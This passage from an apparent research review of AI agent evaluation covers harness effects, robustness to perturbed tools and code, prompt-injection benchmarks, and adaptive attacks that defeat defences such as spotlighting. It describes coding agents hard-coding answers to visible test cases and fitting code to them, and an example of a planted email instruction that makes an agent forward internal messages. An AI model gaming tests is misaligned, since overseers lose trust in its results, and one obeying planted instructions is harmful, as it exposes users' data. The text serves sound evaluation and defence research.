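$$\sqrt{0.003 \times 0.25} \approx 0.027,$$

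or 2.7 points, from the average score over harnesses. The same calculation for the model gives about 8 points.

The choice of harness often affects cost more than score. The model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. Liu and Han found that the most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest for some models, but three to four times as much for another. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) describes a test of 35 successive releases of one harness with a fixed model. Liu and Han report that the updates brought no significant gain in score but almost doubled token use.

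Evidence from outside coding is more limited. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) covers 15 customer-service tasks from tau-bench. Changing only the harness's strategy setting lowered GPT-4o's score from 67% to 40%, a difference of four tasks. But Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 73% to 87%, a difference of two tasks, when it was rerun with the same settings. One strategy was the worst for all three models, which suggests that at least part of the effect is not random variation.

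Harnesses can also change which model ranks first. Hardy and colleagues measured how well rankings from different harnesses agree, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, and 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, where they use websites. The Online-Mind2Web estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range from almost 0 to 0.58. Low agreement would be plausible for web tasks because the harness determines how the model receives a page, for example as text or as a screenshot.

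Current models therefore seem to depend little on which harness they use to repair code, as long as it is properly connected. A faulty connection can still ruin a score, and the results for code repair may not apply to web browsing.

### Deliberate changes to questions, tools and feedback

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how two kinds of training affect an agent's response to changed conditions. In their setting, called OpenAgent, the agent answers questions about places in Beijing, such as a place's phone number, its ticket price or its distance from another place. The agent has 12 tools and needs up to six steps per question. The names and phone numbers are random strings, so the model can't already know the answers.

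The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 6,050 examples. One version learned by imitation, from recordings of successful runs. The other learned by reinforcement learning with GRPO, and 80% of its reward depended on the answer and 20% on the format. They then tested both on 880 questions under normal and changed conditions. Four of the changes need some explanation:

- *Renamed tools.* The tool `search_map_coordinates` becomes `lookup_location_latlong`. In a harder version, it gets a random label such as `Tool_c3d8`. Its description still explains what it does.
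- *A familiar name with a changed meaning.* The tool `calculate_distance_by_coords` is still available, but its description now explains that it returns a fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai, for testing connections. A new tool does the real calculation.
- *Empty returns.* A tool returns nothing and gives no error message. The agent has to notice this and use a spare tool.
- *Reversed dependencies.* Normally, one tool turns a name into coordinates, another turns coordinates into a phone number, and a third turns a phone number into a name. In the test, these lookups run in the opposite direction.

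The table gives accuracy at the end of training. For changes to a single tool, it gives the average of separate tests on three tools.

| Change | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Question surrounded by irrelevant text | 14.0% | 75.2% | 61.0% |
| Tool renamed with synonyms | 27.2% | 78.5% | 90.3% |
| Tool renamed with a random label | 22.4% | 65.2% | 86.0% |
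| Familiar name, changed meaning | 20.8% | 49.8% | 68.7% |
| Empty return | 19.8% | 55.2% | 62.5% |
| Error message that names a replacement tool | 23.1% | 57.3% | 89.1% |
| Reversed dependencies | 20.2% | 39.7% | 43.6% |
| Medical tools and questions instead of places | 26.8% | 59.2% | 87.8% |

Some of these averages understate the effect of changing one tool because they include questions that don't require it. Those questions are unaffected, so scores on the rest must fall by more than the average.

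Reinforcement learning usually produced the more robust agent. A random label lowered its score by 5 points, compared with 17 for the imitation agent. When an error message named a replacement tool, the reinforcement learning agent lost only 2 points because it generally switched to that tool, while the imitation agent lost 25. Lv and colleagues suggest that the imitation agent learned to connect actions with tool names and to treat every response as a success, because its training recordings contained only successful runs. The reinforcement learning agent had made mistakes in training and lost reward for ignoring them.

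This advantage did not extend to questions surrounded by irrelevant text, where the agent trained by reinforcement learning lost 30 points and the agent trained by imitation lost 7. Both agents also did badly when a tool returned nothing. The lack of guidance seems to explain this, since the reinforcement learning agent coped well with a broken tool when a message told it what to do.

The results for familiar names are less clear than they look. In the version with the coordinate lookup, the agent trained with reinforcement learning hardly ever used the old tool, but its accuracy fell from 91.4% to 73.5%. Using the old tool therefore can't account for most of the drop. The agent also made fewer tool calls than usual, so it may have given answers without looking them up.

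The last two rows of the table help separate the effect of changing names from the effect of changing structure. The medical version replaces every tool and question but keeps the same chain of lookups, and the agent trained with reinforcement learning retained 98% of its gain over the untrained model. When the dependencies were reversed, each agent retained only a little over a third of its gain. Agents trained in one environment kept far less of their gain when Xi and colleagues tested them in unrelated environments, where both names and structure differed.

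The imitation agent's score with reversed dependencies also depended on the stage of training. It was between 13% and 17% at three earlier checkpoints, worse than the untrained model, and reached 39.7% only at the last one.

Lv and colleagues repeated many of the tests with a live driving-distance service in place of one of the simulated tools. The patterns were similar, so they do not depend entirely on the artificial setting, but all of these results come from one small model.

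### What did training on perturbed examples repair?

Lv and colleagues then trained imitation agents on data in which 30% of the examples were perturbed. Some of these contained unexpected feedback followed by a correct recovery, some a fatal error followed by a refusal to answer, and others renamed tools. The researchers generated these examples without using the specific test variations.

On a version of the familiar-name test, an agent lost 50.4% of its normal accuracy after ordinary imitation training, but only 4.1% after training with perturbed examples. Training with perturbed examples also taught the agent to recognize impossible tasks. When a necessary tool had failed and there was no alternative, it refused to answer in 99.6% of cases, up from 0.2%. It still answered most of the solvable questions, so it wasn't simply refusing everything.

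It isn't clear whether the training repaired reversed dependencies. In the paper's summary table, the loss on that test falls from 28.0% before the training to 9.8% after it. But the table's figures for agents without the training match the paper's detailed results for the medical questions. The detailed results for reversed dependencies show a loss of 52%.

The agents mostly learned to handle the kinds of disturbance they had practiced. Training only on examples with refusals raised the refusal rate to 99.2% but left a loss of 38.9% on the familiar-name test. Training on examples with unexpected feedback hardly changed the refusal rate, although both kinds of example involve tool errors. Training on examples with renamed tools had some wider benefit because it also reduced the loss on medical questions, but those questions come with renamed tools too.

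This is evidence that unfamiliarity caused many of the original failures, an explanation that Chen and Chen also considered for their altered ALFWorld games. It also means a perturbation test becomes less informative once developers train on similar perturbations.

### The robustness ratio

Rabanser and colleagues summarize the effect of a change with the ratio

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy under the change}}{\text{baseline accuracy}},\ 1\right)$$

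They calculated it separately for faults, environment changes and rewordings. For faults, they made tools fail with a probability of 20%. For environment changes, they changed the names and formats of tools and data. For rewordings, GPT-4o reworded each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning.

The study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used GAIA's 165 assistant tasks, which involve web browsing and files, and the 26 airline tasks from tau-bench that had passed an earlier check for errors. Most models had ratios close to 1 for faults and environment changes, but the ratios for rewordings varied substantially between models. The latest models were only modestly better at handling rewordings, and the ratios had no consistent relationship with task difficulty.

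Agents coped better with broken tools than with new wording, possibly because random faults are easy to overcome. If each call fails independently with a probability of 20%, an immediate retry works four times out of five. In OpenAgent's test with empty returns, retrying doesn't help, and the agent has to find another tool. Two tests of "fault robustness" can therefore require quite different skills.

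The ratio also has a weakness as a measure, because it depends heavily on the baseline. These four hypothetical agents illustrate it:

| Agent | Baseline | Under the change | Ratio | Points lost | Increase in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 18% | 0.90 | 2 | 1.03 times |
| B | 90% | 72% | 0.80 | 18 | 2.8 times |
| C | 90% | 80% | 0.89 | 10 | 2 times |
| D | 20% | 16% | 0.80 | 4 | 1.05 times |

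Agent A is more robust than agent B by the ratio, although B solves four times as many tasks under the change. B and D get the same ratio, but B loses 18 points and D only 4. C looks more robust than D by the ratio and less robust by points lost. A company needs the ratio if it wants to know what share of its automated work would continue after a change. The increase in failures is more relevant if the company has to deal with every failure by hand. Reports should always give the two accuracies beside the ratio, since all the other measures can be calculated from them.

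The limit of 1 introduces a small bias as well. Suppose that a change has no effect on an agent, whose true accuracy is 50% in both conditions, but chance gives the measured difference a standard error of 5 points. The uncapped ratio then varies around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The cap removes the lucky results but keeps the unlucky ones, so the average ratio is about

$$1 - \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.96$$

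An agent that is completely insensitive to the change would appear slightly fragile. A small benchmark makes this bias larger.

A ratio near 1 can also hide changes in both directions. If an agent fails ten tasks that it solved under normal conditions and solves ten others that it failed, its ratio is still 1. Comparing results task by task would reveal these changes, but only reruns under normal conditions would show how many outcomes change by chance.

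### Rewriting the request or the code

Users' requests are often shorter and vaguer than the issues in coding benchmarks. *RealSWE* (2026) evaluates coding agents on more realistic requests and finds that the missing detail that matters most is the desired behavior for a bug fix and the motivation for a new feature. It suggests that coding tools should ask for these details before starting work, or infer them from the request and the codebase.

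This differs from Rabanser and colleagues' rewordings, which are supposed to preserve all the information. If a request no longer describes the desired behavior, several solutions may be reasonable, and the hidden tests might accept only one. *RealSWE* also gives the agent a single message and doesn't let it ask questions. A low score could come from poor guessing, but an agent that can ask the user might do much better.

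*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) kept the request the same and rewrote the codebase without changing its behavior. It used 14 types of rewriting. Some resemble ordinary maintenance, such as renaming a local variable or swapping the two branches of a condition. Others are deliberately strange, such as adding a function that never runs but has a name taken from the issue. For each variant, a program chose three types at random and applied them to the files that needed fixing and to a random selection of other files.

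The researchers tested four models in two harnesses on 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, which gave 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. Scores fell by up to 6.7 points, and the drop was statistically significant in six combinations. If the threshold was the usual 5%, chance alone would produce about one significant drop. Agents also took up to 9.9% more steps, and token costs rose by up to 23.0%, even in some cases where success rates barely changed.

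No model was consistently the most robust. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B was among the least affected in mini-SWE-agent but the most affected in OpenCode. With so few tasks, some of these ranking differences may be due to chance, but a model's robustness score in one harness is still weak evidence of its robustness in another.

Changes to the format of a tool have had much less effect. In OpenAgent, renaming the field that contains a tool's inputs, or returning plain text instead of structured data, changed both trained agents' accuracy by about a point or less. This agrees with the high environment ratios in Rabanser and colleagues' tests. But these are all text interfaces, and an agent that works from screenshots has the different problem of finding a button that has moved or changed its appearance. Real websites also change over time, and Zhu and colleagues' audit found that this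 had already made OSWorld's browser scores too low.

### Is the changed task still solvable and equally hard?

A lower score is evidence of fragility only if the change hasn't made the task impossible or harder. It is easier to check that a task is still solvable than to check that it is no harder. Mahmud and colleagues first applied every type of rewriting to three projects with about 43,000 tests in total, and every test gave the same result as before. They then ran each task's own tests on each variant and kept the variant only if the tests passed and failed as they did on the original code. These checks can miss a change in behavior that no test covers.

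A known solution can prove more directly that a task is still solvable. In ALFWorld, the Patrol script solved all the unseen games with silent failures once it could repeat an action, so none of those games had become impossible. Rewordings are harder to check this way because a script doesn't read the request. If the model that rewrites an instruction drops a condition, the agent will seem fragile even though it followed the new text.

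Showing that two versions of a task are equally difficult is much harder than showing that their code behaves the same. Adding a useless function named after a word in the issue doesn't change the program's behavior, but it gives anyone who searches for that word an extra irrelevant result to check. A human programmer would probably need more time too. The confusing code does lower the agent's score, but the drop doesn't prove that the agent doesn't understand what the code does.

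Reversing the dependencies in OpenAgent also changes the number of steps a question takes, which makes some questions harder and others easier. Finding a place's coordinates from its name normally takes one lookup. When all three lookups are reversed, it takes two, first from the name to a phone number and then from the phone number to coordinates. Finding a phone number from a name then takes one lookup instead of two.

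An untrained model can serve as a rough control, since it has no habits from the training environment. With reversed dependencies, the untrained model lost 31% of its accuracy and the two trained agents each lost 52%. The test was probably harder for all three models, but the trained agents had additional trouble. With medical questions, the untrained model lost 9%, the imitation agent 28% and the reinforcement learning agent 4%, so greater difficulty explains little of the imitation agent's drop. The control is imperfect because the untrained model starts at 29% accuracy, so it already fails the hardest questions and its losses come from easier ones.

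Another control is to apply the same change to tasks the model can't have memorized, as Chen and colleagues did with their disguised code.

Agents can also undo a perturbation. When Mahmud and colleagues added unused code containing words from the issue to too many files, agents often noticed and restored the original code from the project's history. A high score would then show only that the agent had removed the test condition. To prevent this, the researchers limited these additions to ten files per pass. Most of the remaining effect came from so few tasks that a person could read the rewritten code and judge whether it had become harder to follow.

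## How does measured resistance to attack depend on the attacks chosen?

Unlike a tool that fails by accident, an attacker can watch what the agent does and try something else. The most studied attack on agents is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in something the agent reads to try to redirect it. In an example from Anthropic's September 2026 system card, an email contains hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. If a user asks an agent to summarize the inbox and the attack works, the agent forwards the messages as if the user had asked it to.

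### Three measures of success

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, introduced a benchmark that gives agents 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking software. It pairs these tasks with attackers' goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. There are now over 900 such pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Ordinary programs check the final state of the software, because text that fools an agent might also fool a model acting as judge. AgentDojo reports three measures:

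- *benign utility*, the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack,
- *utility under attack*, the share of pairs in which it completes the user's task, without harmful side effects, despite an attack,
- *attack success rate*, the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is met.

The attack success rate is misleading alone because an agent must be able to carry out the attacker's task for the attack to succeed. It is roughly the chance that the agent obeys the planted text multiplied by the chance that it then completes what the text asks for. In this hypothetical example, each agent is equally good at users' and attackers' tasks, and it abandons the user's task whenever it obeys an attacker:

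| Agent | Benign utility | Obeys planted text | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Weak | 20% | 60% | 8% | 12% |
| Strong | 80% | 20% | 64% | 16% |

An agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of 0%, which is a perfect score. The weak agent obeys attackers three times as often as the strong one, but it looks safer because it is less able to complete their tasks. In AgentDojo, evaluators can correct for this by giving the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary request and measuring how often it completes the task. Dividing the attack success rate by this completion rate gives 60% for the weak agent and 20% for the strong one.

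Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weaker models often tried to follow the attacker's instructions but failed to carry them out. That pattern no longer holds in general. In a 2026 competition covering 13 models, the correlation between capability and attack success was weak and not statistically significant, and the largest of three Claude models was the hardest of the three to attack.

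A defence can also lower the attack success rate by stopping the agent from working. One detector in the original AgentDojo tests ended the run whenever it suspected an injection, and its false alarms substantially reduced benign utility. Developers of defences therefore often report utility too, as *StepGuard* (2026) does for a model that checks an agent's actions before they run. *StepGuard* also uses AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which some third-party instructions are helpful. An agent that ignores every instruction it finds in a document would resist attacks in AgentDyn but fail some of the user's tasks.

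### An average over attacks, or the worst one

Most benchmarks use a fixed list of attacks. If $s(a)$ is the success rate of attack $a$ against an agent, a list of $m$ attacks measures the average below on the left. The maximum on the right is the worst case, where $\mathcal{A}$ contains everything an attacker could plant:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s(a_j) \qquad\qquad s_{\max} = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} s(a)$$

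Adding weak attacks to the set tested lowers the average success rate but doesn't change the highest one. An attacker can exceed that highest rate by choosing a different attack for each case. If two attacks each succeed in 30% of cases, but never in the same ones, an attacker who always picks the right one succeeds in 60%. Debenedetti and colleagues tested four differently worded attacks on GPT-4o. When they counted a case as a success for the attacker if any of the four worked, the success rate was about 10 percentage points higher than with the best single wording.

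Small details of an attack can greatly change its success rate. When the planted text addressed GPT-4o or its user by the wrong name, the success rate fell from about 46% to 23 or 24%. An evaluator who reuses an old list of attacks on a new model without updating such details may therefore overestimate the model's robustness.

Measured resistance also depends on which models the attacks previously worked on. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,679 successful attacks from the 2026 competition and reran them on every model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. A test built from attacks on weak models can therefore greatly overstate a strong model's resistance.

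### What happened when researchers adapted the attacks?

An adaptive attacker knows or learns how a defence works and adjusts the attack to it. The result approaches the maximum from below.

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences on agents built on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. They used 100 cases from InjecAgent, a prompt-injection benchmark. The standard attacks succeeded in 56% of cases against the undefended Vicuna agent, and one defence cut this to 12%. Against the undefended Llama agent, they succeeded in only 9%. The researchers then used automated search to tailor an attack to each defence, and the success rate rose above 50% in all 14 combinations of agent and defence that they tested.

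Tailoring the attack to the defence raised its success rate well beyond what optimization alone achieved. One defence rephrases outside text before the agent reads it. On the Llama agent, an attack optimized without regard to this defence succeeded in 8% of cases, compared with 54% for one optimized to survive the rephrasing. These attacks required full access to the model and the defence, which an outsider attacking a commercial agent wouldn't have. Zhan and colleagues tested each defence alone, and a combination might have held up better.

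Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Some of the 12 protect against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. These are the results for three defences tested on AgentDojo:

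| Defence | How it works | AgentDojo's fixed attacks | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Special markers separate trusted from untrusted text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | The user's request appears again after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | The model trains on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited the scoring. Four separate detectors did little better than the defences in the table. Adaptive search got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. Another defence, MELON, partly relies on attackers not knowing how it works, but this secrecy helped only a little. The search succeeded in 76% of cases without that knowledge and in 95% with it.

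The attacks behind the two columns of rates differ in effort as well as in adaptation, since a search can try many candidates on each case. The rates therefore don't show how much harder each defence made the attack. A defence that raises the number of attempts needed from five to 500 may be worth having even if the attacker eventually succeeds. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as a limited layer against unsophisticated attacks.

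Even a strong automated search can miss attacks that people find. On a subset of the defences and scenarios, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 participants in an online contest collectively succeeded every time. The search and the contest didn't involve equal effort, but the automated results still understate the worst case.

Newer models appear to follow the same pattern. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three recent Claude models blocked nearly all jailbreaks that used a fixed disguise, and that most of the attacks that still worked were adaptive.

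### Success by number of attempts

Attackers can usually try more than once, or send the same email to a thousand people. If attempts are independent, the pass@k formula, $1-(1-p)^k$, also gives an attacker's chance of at least one success. With a 1% success rate per attempt and 100 attempts, that chance is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Anthropic measured a 1% rate for its browser agent against an adaptive attacker, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem".

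Real attempts are rarely independent, mainly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that 10% of attempts succeed in one scenario out of ten, and none succeed in the other nine. The average is 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts on each scenario the attacker has almost certainly broken the weak one and none of the rest. The success rate is then 10%, rather than the 63% expected from independent attempts with a 1% chance each. Similar attempts also tend to fail for the same reason. An attacker who improves with practice, however, will succeed more often than the first attempt would predict.

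The table compares the formula with several published results. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the rest from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. The last column applies the formula to the rate per attempt.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Success within that number | If independent |
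|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed list | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Opus 5, fixed list | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| Opus 5, coding, automated attacker | 0.56% | 200 | 13 of 40 scenarios | 67% |
| Opus 5, computer use, automated attacker | 0.54% | 200 | 1 of 14 scenarios | 66% |

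The formula overestimates the attacker's success in every row. The last two rows have nearly the same success rate per attempt, but the attacker succeeded in a third of the coding scenarios and only one of the computer-use scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 computer-use attempts succeeded, all in that one scenario, so the average rate of 0.54% would hide a serious problem for anyone running an agent in that scenario.

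A safeguard can also lower the success rate per attempt without reducing the share of scenarios that a persistent attacker eventually breaks. Anthropic has added probes that inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. With Opus 4.8 on computer-use tasks, the probes lowered the attacker's success rate per attempt from 7.1% to 5.1%, but the attacker broke eight of the 14 scenarios with the probes and seven without them.

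The competition run by Dziemian and colleagues provides similar evidence from human attackers. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. An attack usually counted only if it caused a harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's final answer. Success per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet participants succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini in all 37.

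For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants did not run out of working attacks. Successes sometimes became more frequent after someone found a reusable approach, and one such template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios, on nine models. A single discovery can therefore produce many successes, which is another way that attempts depend on one another.

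The competition's success rates also depend on whether unsubmitted attempts are counted. Participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging, and they never submitted three quarters of their attempts. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

### Do fixed and adaptive tests rank models the same way?

Anthropic's July card includes two tests. The first uses a fixed list of 1,130 attacks from a later competition. In the second, professional attackers targeted agents in a web browser, with ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. The table gives results for models with extended reasoning and no added safeguards.

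| Model | Fixed list, success within 15 attempts | Browser, success per attempt | Browser scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 3.7% | 11 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 29.7% | 71 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 31.5% | 81 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.9% | 9 of 129 |

Sonnet 5 did worst against the fixed list of attacks but best in the browser test. Mythos 5 did about as well as Opus 5 on the list, but attackers broke more than six times as many of its browser scenarios as of Opus 5's. The two tests also used different environments and harnesses, so the reversal may not be due to attackers adapting. Still, a buyer who relied only on the fixed-list results could have chosen a poor browser agent.

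"Adaptive" can also describe different kinds of test. In Anthropic's coding test, the automated attacker practised on earlier models before applying what it had learned to Opus 5. In the computer-use test, the attacker optimized its attacks directly against the test scenarios. The coding result is further from the worst case than the computer-use result, because an attacker that had practised on Opus 5 itself might have found more successful attacks.

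### What each kind of test can support

A fixed list of attacks is better than adaptive attacks for detecting whether an update has made an agent more vulnerable to known attacks. It is practical to run on every new version, anyone with the list can repeat the test, and all agents face the same attacks. Adaptive results vary with the attacker's skill, knowledge and budget. Nasr and colleagues warn that their rates aren't necessarily comparable across defences, and Dziemian and colleagues note that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on their results.

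An agent with a high attack success rate on a fixed list of published attacks is plainly unsafe. A low rate is evidence only that the agent resists those attacks, and it becomes less informative as developers train against them. Anthropic has retired one such benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

A successful adaptive attack proves that someone with the stated access and effort can break the defence. When adaptive attacks fail, a better one might still succeed, though the failure is stronger evidence of robustness if the attackers knew how the defence worked and had many attempts. Dziemian and colleagues call their attack success rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, since participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less, but a more skilled one could still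 exceed those rates.

Neither kind of test measures how often agents will be hijacked in use, which also depends on how many people attack them and whether anyone notices the failed attempts.

Even a result of zero depends on the attacks chosen. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true share of breakable ones could be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence, for the same attackers with ten attempts each. Anthropic's card doesn't specify whether the attackers designed their attacks to get past those safeguards. If they didn't, the zero is closer to a result from a fixed list of attacks, like the 1% and 2% success rates that rose above 95% once Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks.

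## What do held-out tests reveal, and what do they miss?

Developers can hold back some tasks to check whether an agent's gain extends beyond the tasks they used to build it. But success on held-out tasks is evidence only about tasks that differ from the old ones in similar ways, just as resistance to a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence about other attacks. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues therefore propose that the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more the held-out test should differ from the material its developers worked with.

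### Matching the test to the claim

Kapoor and colleagues distinguish four levels of generality for agent benchmarks. In 2024, they checked how many of 17 benchmarks had a held-out set suited to the benchmark's level.

| Claim about the agent | Example | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can do one task under fixed conditions | US grade-school math problems | More samples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
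| It can do one task even when conditions change | Booking flights after the website changes its layout | Samples from changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| It can do any task in one domain | Browsing the web | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| It can work in different domains | Browsing the web and controlling robots | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Only five of the 17 benchmarks met the standard, even though a stated plan to add a suitable held-out set was enough to qualify. Seven had neither a held-out set nor a plan for one. The researchers often had to guess which level a benchmark's creators had in mind, so the numbers in individual rows are less certain than the overall result.

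The web-browsing agent STeP shows why the level matters. In 2024 it scored 35.8% on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of six websites, and led the leaderboard by more than 10 points. STeP's developers had written routines for the benchmark's specific tasks. To open a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, for example, the agent added "/user/" and the person's name to the current web address.

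That routine would work for other users on the same site, so a held-out set of similar tasks would not expose its limits. It would fail if the site changed its addresses, and it is useless on most other sites. An agent may also need many such routines in one task. If a task needs 24 and each has a 1% chance of breaking, about 21% of tasks will fail. STeP's developers wanted to handle a known set of tasks, and the design is reasonable for that purpose. But WebArena had no held-out tasks to test whether the 35.8% success rate applies to the web in general.

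Some recent studies of automatic harness improvement do hold tasks out. *HarnessCompass* (2026) tunes a harness on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and tests it on the other 450. This test can support a claim about fixing issues in the same 12 Python projects, the narrowest level in the table. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) tunes one harness on tasks from five benchmarks at once, then tests it on other tasks from those benchmarks and on five more benchmarks not used in the first stage of tuning. These tests can support a broader claim.

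### Private tasks

Kapoor and colleagues also recommend that developers consider keeping held-out tasks secret. SWE-Bench Pro does this for part of its collection. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), it has 1,865 tasks, including some from companies' proprietary code, and only 731 are in the public set.

Keeping tasks private prevents several problems that affect public ones. An agent can't find the fix for a company's internal code on the web, a model is unlikely to have trained on it, and developers can't write routines for tasks they haven't seen. But if private tasks use the same format and grading method as the public ones, habits that suit that format will still help on both.

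Keeping tasks private also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks (66%). Many of the repairs changed only how the grader ran the tests, but in 141 tasks the main problem was a test that required something the instructions did not state. If the private tasks came from the same process, they probably have similar defects. A lower score on a private set could then reflect worse tasks as well as less familiar ones.

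The same caution applies to using a newer public benchmark as a substitute for a held-out set. *Vibe Coding* reports that Claude Fable 5 scores 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified but 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, and attributes the difference to benchmark inflation. Some of the difference may be inflation, but SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are harder and sometimes broken, which would lower scores even without memorization.

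Other benchmarks, such as AgentSWE and OWE-Bench (both from late 2026), hide some test cases only from the agent and only during the run. Each gives the agent visible cases to develop against, then grades its finished work on the hidden ones. Because the hidden cases for both benchmarks are public, future developers could train or tune on them.

### High visible scores, low hidden scores

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests how well coding agents can build other agents. The benchmark has 25 tasks of three types. In the ten Creation tasks, the coding agent builds an agent from scratch to meet a written requirement, such as translating scientific PDFs or operating a desktop computer. In the ten Editing tasks, it adds features to an existing agent. In the five Optimization tasks, it tries to raise a working agent's score on an established benchmark.

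Each Creation or Editing task has two visible cases. The coding agent can submit versions of its work, see their scores on those cases and revise. The evaluators then freeze the result and run it on six hidden cases. Another model grades each run from 0 to 100 against the written requirement, and a run that crashes, times out or produces no usable output scores zero.

Five models built agents for all ten Creation tasks, which gave 50 runs. In 11 of these, the score on the visible cases had reached at least 90 by the end of development. The same 11 agents averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. All 50 runs together averaged 11.2, so a visible score of 90 or more was no sign of a better agent. (The comparison is rough, because the 11 runs may come from tasks with easy visible cases and hard hidden ones.)

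Overfitting explains only part of the gap of more than 80 points. One of the 11 agents contained hard-coded answers to its two visible cases. But the hidden cases also test stated requirements that the visible cases leave out, so a coding agent that builds only what the two examples need will fail them even if it didn't hard-code any answers. Many agents also didn't run. Of the hidden-case executions that the researchers traced, 58% failed a basic validity check, nearly always because of an error or a timeout.

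Choosing runs by their high visible scores also makes the gap look larger than it usually is. In a follow-up, the researchers rebuilt all ten Creation tasks with 2.5 times as much time per case and stricter instructions. The final visible scores averaged 70.3 and the hidden scores 31.5, which is still a gap of about 39 points. Every task showed a gap.

The Optimization tasks come closer to isolating overfitting, because their visible and hidden cases appear to be drawn at random from one pool, and neither set is missing any requirements. The tuned agents gained 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones, about 14% as much.

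Luck may explain much of that loss. The five Optimization tasks have only about 22 visible cases each, and the evaluators kept the version with the highest visible score. With so few cases, the best of five equally good versions could look about 12 points better than it was.

The code is evidence that luck wasn't the only cause. In 14 of the 25 Optimization runs, the researchers found parts of the code written to fit the visible cases. On PinchBench, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorted tasks by keyword and gave each visible category its own instructions. Its agent gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the hidden ones.

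Removing the visible cases would not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues varied the number of visible cases on two Creation tasks, with three runs per condition. With none, agents that translate PDFs scored 0 on the hidden cases and agents that make slides scored 4.2. With two, the scores were 34.3 and 33.5. With four, the PDF score did not improve further and the slide score fell to 15.2, but results from three runs vary too much to show that additional cases do harm. In another repeated test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 on the same Editing task. The main comparison has only one run per model and task, so its rankings of individual models are not very reliable.

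### Visible scores that ranked models well

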